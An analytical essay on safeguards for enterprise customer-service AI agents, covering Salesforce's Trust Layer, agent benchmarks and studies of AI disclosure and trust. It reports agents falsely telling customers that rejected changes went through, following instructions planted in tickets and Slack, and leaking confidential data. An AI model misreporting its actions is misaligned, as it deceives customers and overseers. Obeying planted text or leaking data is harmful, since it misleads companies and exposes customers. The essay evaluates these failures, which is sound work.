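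At Salesforce, Shih had said that keeping prompts out of a model's training was perhaps the most important safeguard, but Meta (2025) told people in its notice about business chats that it might use their messages to improve its AI. Meta also told them that it would label AI responses and that some might be wrong. A small shop may not mind, especially when the agent is free to use in its ads. A bank that asked whether the model would learn from its customers' messages would find Meta's answer much less reassuring than Salesforce's.

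Others at Meta made an argument similar to Shih's earlier one. Meta's *How to Build an AI Agent Your Business and Your Customer Can* says that every business wants an agent to handle customer conversations, but fewer trust one enough to let it do so. James Detmer, a product director, says an agent has to earn the trust of the business, partly by learning when to hand over to a person, and then the trust of the customer.

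By 2026 Shih was talking mostly about jobs, but her account of her last months running Meta's group explains how she came to trust AI agents herself. "Seeing is believing," she told Platformer. She had watched one or two people do design work that used to need researchers, designers and several kinds of engineers. Under heavy pressure to deliver, she looked for other work she could speed up the same way, including marketing and privacy policy, with experts reviewing the final output.

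But she did not trust AI with everything. She warned that inexperienced workers who can't tell good AI output from bad may simply pass it on, so human review depends on the reviewer's ability. Her nonprofit matches young job seekers with human mentors because it found that they did not want AI ones. She also told Angelo that people with moral objections to AI were the ones she wanted to help steer it.

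## How the proposed safeguards work and what tests show

On CXOTalk, Shih gave an example of the work she wanted AI to do. A customer writes that a wireless router isn't working, lists the fixes already tried and describes strange flashing lights. Software finds help articles about the same problem and drafts a reply for a support employee. The Einstein Trust Layer was Salesforce's main safeguard for requests like this one.

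### The router request, step by step

Patrick Stokes explained the stages in the 2023 demonstration that Salesforce published. The launch version would have handled the router roughly as follows.

The employee clicks a button to call up a prompt template, a set of instructions written in advance with gaps for the details of the case. Stokes's finished prompt was longer than the email it produced, so few employees would bother to write one themselves. A template also makes replies more consistent, but a mistake in it affects every reply.

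The software fills the gaps with company records, such as the customer's router model, earlier complaints and a relevant help article. It should fetch only records that the employee is allowed to see. This protects other customers' data only if the company limits which accounts each employee can open.

Salesforce calls adding these records to the prompt "grounding." Shih presented it as the way to combat hallucinations, and it helps because the model can use the article as well as what it learned in training. But the model can still misread the article, and if the article is outdated, even a faithful summary will be wrong.

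Data masking then replaces the customer's name and other sensitive details with placeholders. This limits what the model's provider receives, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be true. Masking could also miss a detail in an ordinary sentence, such as "the house behind the fire station". And sometimes the model may need a hidden detail, such as the address when the real cause is a local outage.

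The prompt next passes through a secure gateway that controls which model receives it. Stokes gave three options: OpenAI's models, models running inside Salesforce's private cloud, and models that a company already runs with Amazon or Google. Salesforce also promised zero retention, meaning the provider neither stores the prompt nor trains on it. This addresses the fear that a client list pasted into a chatbot would stay there. However, the company can't see whether the provider deletes the prompt, so it has to rely on the contract.

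When the model returns a draft, the software scores it for toxicity, such as abusive language. This score doesn't measure accuracy, so a polite reply that tells the customer to reset the wrong device would pass. The software also keeps an audit record of the prompt and the user, which helps a company work out what went wrong.

Finally, the employee accepts, edits or rejects the draft. This is the only step where anyone checks whether the advice is correct. Shih also mentioned citations, which make checking easier because the employee can open the source. But an employee who knows little about routers, or has a long queue, may send the draft without checking it.

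### When the company's own records are wrong

Shih acknowledged that a company's help articles might be incomplete or out of date, and recommended using Data Cloud to bring in more information. That helps if the right answer is somewhere else in the company, but it can also add records that contradict each other.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of AI agents in a commercial product that simulates a company's software, including Salesforce, the support system Zendesk and the chat system Slack. The researchers asked the agents for the status of a support ticket and told them to check two Slack channels for updates first. Zendesk listed the ticket as solved, but the researchers had planted messages in both channels saying it had reopened. Sixteen of the 19 models reported the ticket as open, in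 47 of 57 runs.

The instruction to check Slack makes this mistake easier to forgive, and a human employee might have believed the messages too. But grounding worked as intended here, since the models answered from company records, and some of those records were false. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged the conflict between Zendesk and Slack and still reported the ticket as open.

### Shih's four layers

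When a CXOTalk listener asked who decides what is ethical in using customer data, Shih described four layers of protection, the first of which was the Trust Layer.

1. **Technology.** The Trust Layer's checks are part of the software. Shih said companies couldn't turn off zero retention or the audit trail.
2. **Product rules.** Salesforce sets conditions for using its products. One is that an AI talking to a company's customer, by chat or by voice, must identify itself as an AI. Shih said this was a choice Salesforce believed in strongly, not a technical limitation.
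3. **Company policies.** Each company has its own terms of service and privacy policy. Salesforce published its ethical AI principles so that companies without the resources to write their own could use them.
4. **The ethics office.** Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use helped design its products and advised some of its larger customers.

The layers offer weaker protection further down the list. Software applies the first to everyone, while the second depends on Salesforce enforcing its rules. The third depends on what each company chooses to adopt, and the fourth is advice. The person with the broken router benefits from the first two without knowing about them, but has no say in the others. None of the layers, as Shih described them, includes checks by an outside body.

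### How often AI agents get the work right

The Trust Layer's last step depended on an employee reading the draft. An AI agent can answer the customer directly or change the company's records, so its accuracy matters much more.

In May 2025, Salesforce's research group published a test of this, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented two companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, and filled Salesforce systems with about 29,000 and 55,000 made-up records respectively. Over 60% of the professionals who tried each system rated it realistic or highly realistic. The researchers then gave nine language models 19 kinds of task, such as sending a case to the right team or checking a quote against company rules.

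In the one-step version, the agent received the whole request at once. In the multi-step version, another language model played the user and gave out information a little at a time, so the agent had to ask questions. The agent succeeded on about 58% of one-step tasks and 35% of multi-step tasks.

Both numbers are for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they come from different companies. Its success fell from 58% to 30% at the consumer company, which is closer to the router case, and from 54% to 35% at the business company. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of the model's failures and found that in nine, the agent hadn't obtained all the information it needed. In the router case, an agent that doesn't ask which lights are flashing may well pick the wrong help article.

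The model did best at following set procedures. Of these tasks, it completed 83% of the one-step ones at one company and 90% at the other. On tasks that required finding and interpreting text, as the router request does, it scored only about 35%. That score may be low partly because the researchers graded some written answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer.

These results are for early-2025 models running in a general-purpose setup, not in Agentforce. Training a model for business tasks can help a lot. *CRMWeaver* (2025) reports that a small model trained this way averaged 56% on the same benchmark at the business company and 57% at the consumer company, about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro's one-step scores. Before that training, it scored about 20%.

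Salesforce published two newer tests in October 2026. In *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the best models succeeded 91% of the time on 97 multi-step tasks, and Koa, Salesforce's own model, succeeded 87% of the time. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks and found success rates of 64% to 84%. To pass, an agent had to meet every condition set for the task, which could include giving the right reply, taking the right actions and leaving other records unchanged.

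These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because the older benchmark mostly tested whether agents could find the right answer, while the newer ones test whether agents carry out a transaction correctly. Results also differ widely between the two new tests. GPT-5.5 passed 92% of the customer service tasks in the smaller test and 60% of the customer support tasks in the larger one, so either score alone would give a buyer a poor idea of what to expect.

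Customer support was the hardest area in the larger test, with an average success rate of 56% and a rate of 68% for the best system. Shih had recommended starting with customer service, but with employees reviewing the drafts. The results support keeping that review for now, at least for complicated requests.

Reviewing the reply isn't always enough, however. For the four systems they examined this way, Banerjee and colleagues found that judging only the reply would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points. In one case, an agent put through a $15.50 purchase twice. Its message looked fine, and the mistake showed up only in the customer's loyalty points, which stood at 310 instead of 155. An employee approving the message would probably have missed it.

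Another problem is that a system may complete a task once and fail it the next time. The top system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed about 86% of tasks on average over three rounds, but only 78% of the tasks in all three.

### Whether agents protect confidential information

Huang and colleagues also asked the agents for information they should have refused to reveal, such as another customer's phone number, internal sales figures or unpublished pricing. With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of these requests.

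The researchers then told the models to decline requests for sensitive information. On one-step requests, refusals rose to between 2% and 63%, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24%, while its success on two kinds of customer-facing task fell from 39% to 33%. This was the largest drop in task success, and most of the other models lost less than a point. GPT-4o mini refused the most with no drop in task success, but it had scored under 9% on those tasks before the instruction. Llama 4 Maverick's task success rose slightly, but it still refused almost no requests. In multi-step conversations, task success usually fell further, by up to 11 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

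Masking and zero retention wouldn't have prevented these leaks, because they protect data from the company that runs the model, not from the person asking. Access limits would help far more, because an agent can't give out another customer's phone number if it can't look it up. The agents in the test could query the company's database directly, so the results show how models behave without other safeguards.

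Permissions don't solve the problem when an agent needs a document that also contains a secret. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study with several authors from Microsoft, tested office agents on tasks that each involved some information the recipient needed and some the recipient shouldn't see. Depending on the model, agents disclosed something sensitive in 16% to 51% of cases. Models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but delivered only about half of what the recipient needed.

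Those models were fairly old by the time of the study. Sadon and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 41 tasks. They found a violation in 40% of the runs that produced an answer. In 249 of the 2,304 runs, the agent sent sensitive data to the wrong audience. The best models had violations in 22% to 24% of their runs.

The researchers built nearly every task around a temptation, and most of the instructions didn't mention who was allowed to see what, so the result doesn't mean that agents misbehave 40% of the time in ordinary office work. But the temptations were realistic. For example, a customer might ask about the health of an account when the answer sits next to a confidential score for how likely that customer is to leave.

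The results also varied by task. GPT-6 Astra had no violations on tickets containing patients' data, but a third of its runs on tasks with confidential fields or planted documents had violations. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on those tasks but badly on refunds. This supports Shih's view that trust depends on the task. A company would do well to test an agent on its own tasks before relying on an overall score.

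### Putting more of the rules outside the model

In 2023, Salesforce's presentations focused on cleaning up what went into a model and checking what came out. By 2026, Salesforce was also using fixed structure to limit what an agent could do. Chen and colleagues describe Agent Script, a language companies use to specify how an agent should work. The script directs each request to a specialised part of the agent and determines which tools that part can use.

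This is a stronger safeguard than telling a model what not to do. If the part that handles broken routers has no tool for issuing refunds, it can't issue one, whatever the customer types. Salesforce still uses language models, though. Agent Script includes instructions in ordinary language, which the model has to interpret, and Salesforce used these scripts to train Koa.

Limiting an agent's tools also doesn't stop it from saying something false. An agent that can't issue a refund might still promise that one is on its way. The most common violation Sadon and colleagues found, in 290 runs, was a false claim about what the agent had done or what was in the records. Typically, the system rejected a change and the agent told the customer that it had gone through.

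Text planted in a company's records can also mislead agents. In one task, a customer wrote in a support ticket that the company had already approved a 20% credit, although staff had recorded elsewhere that it hadn't. Agents followed various kinds of planted text in 266 runs.

On the tasks where Banerjee and colleagues set explicit prohibitions, agents respected them 91% of the time but completed the whole task correctly only 67% of the time. Some agents may have avoided the forbidden action only because they did very little or lacked the necessary tool. A company that counts only violations could therefore choose an agent that is safe mainly because it does little.

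### Does telling customers about AI raise their trust?

Shih's rule that an AI must identify itself matches what most customers in Salesforce's surveys said they wanted, but experiments suggest that this disclosure may lower customers' trust.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for marking, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that a human had reviewed the AI's work didn't prevent the loss of trust. It also made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to a summary from the journal that published the experiments, OBHDP (2025).

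One explanation is that people expect human effort in this kind of work. In Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, 94 people read a manager's letter dismissing an employee. Those who learned that the manager had drafted it with ChatGPT found this way of writing it less typical and saw the manager as less committed and less authentic. The researchers argue that the reaction starts with AI seeming unusual. If so, it may weaken as AI becomes routine.

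These experiments are mainly about people who use AI to do their own work. They apply best to the support employee who sends an AI-written reply about the router. Shih's rule, as she described it, doesn't clearly cover that case because it is about customers dealing with the AI itself.

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied that situation in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. When a voice chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot, drivers' response rates fell by about 11%. This is good evidence that disclosure can hurt a business, but not that it reduces trust, because some drivers may have trusted the chatbot's information and just not wanted to talk to it.

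Not disclosing the use of AI can also reduce satisfaction and trust. In lab experiments on complaints to a food delivery platform, described in *Chatbots in Disguise*, satisfaction fell only among participants who weren't told whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose even more trust when someone else exposes their use of AI than when they disclose it themselves, so University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less, research finds* (2025) suggests that openness may still be the better policy.

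Gaining trust is also different from deserving it. A company gains trust when more people are willing to rely on its chatbot, and deserves it if the chatbot gives correct answers and handles data properly. Hiding the fact that it is a chatbot might make more people willing to rely on it, but would not improve its answers or its handling of data.

Ideally, people would trust AI as much as its reliability warrants. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) calls this calibrated trust and describes disclosure as one way to inform it. By this standard, disclosure can be helpful when it lowers trust. Customers have reason to be careful when the best system in a test fails about a third of customer support tasks.

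A label alone is a crude way to achieve this. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people in which labelling a news story "AI-generated" reduced trust by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. The label therefore didn't help readers tell true stories from false ones.

In a small experiment with 40 news readers, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) found that both detailed and one-line disclosures of AI use made people check sources more often, but only the detailed ones lowered trust. If the same is true in customer service, a short notice with a link to the help article could be more useful than a long explanation of how the AI works.

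The best case for Shih's disclosure rule holds even if the rule doesn't raise trust. Customers who know that the adviser is an AI can double-check its instructions, withhold sensitive details or ask for a person. Companies may be tempted to hide the AI if a disguised chatbot gets more responses. A rule in Salesforce's products removes that temptation for companies that use them but not for their competitors, which is a good argument for requiring disclosure by law, as the EU has done with the transparency duties in its AI Act.
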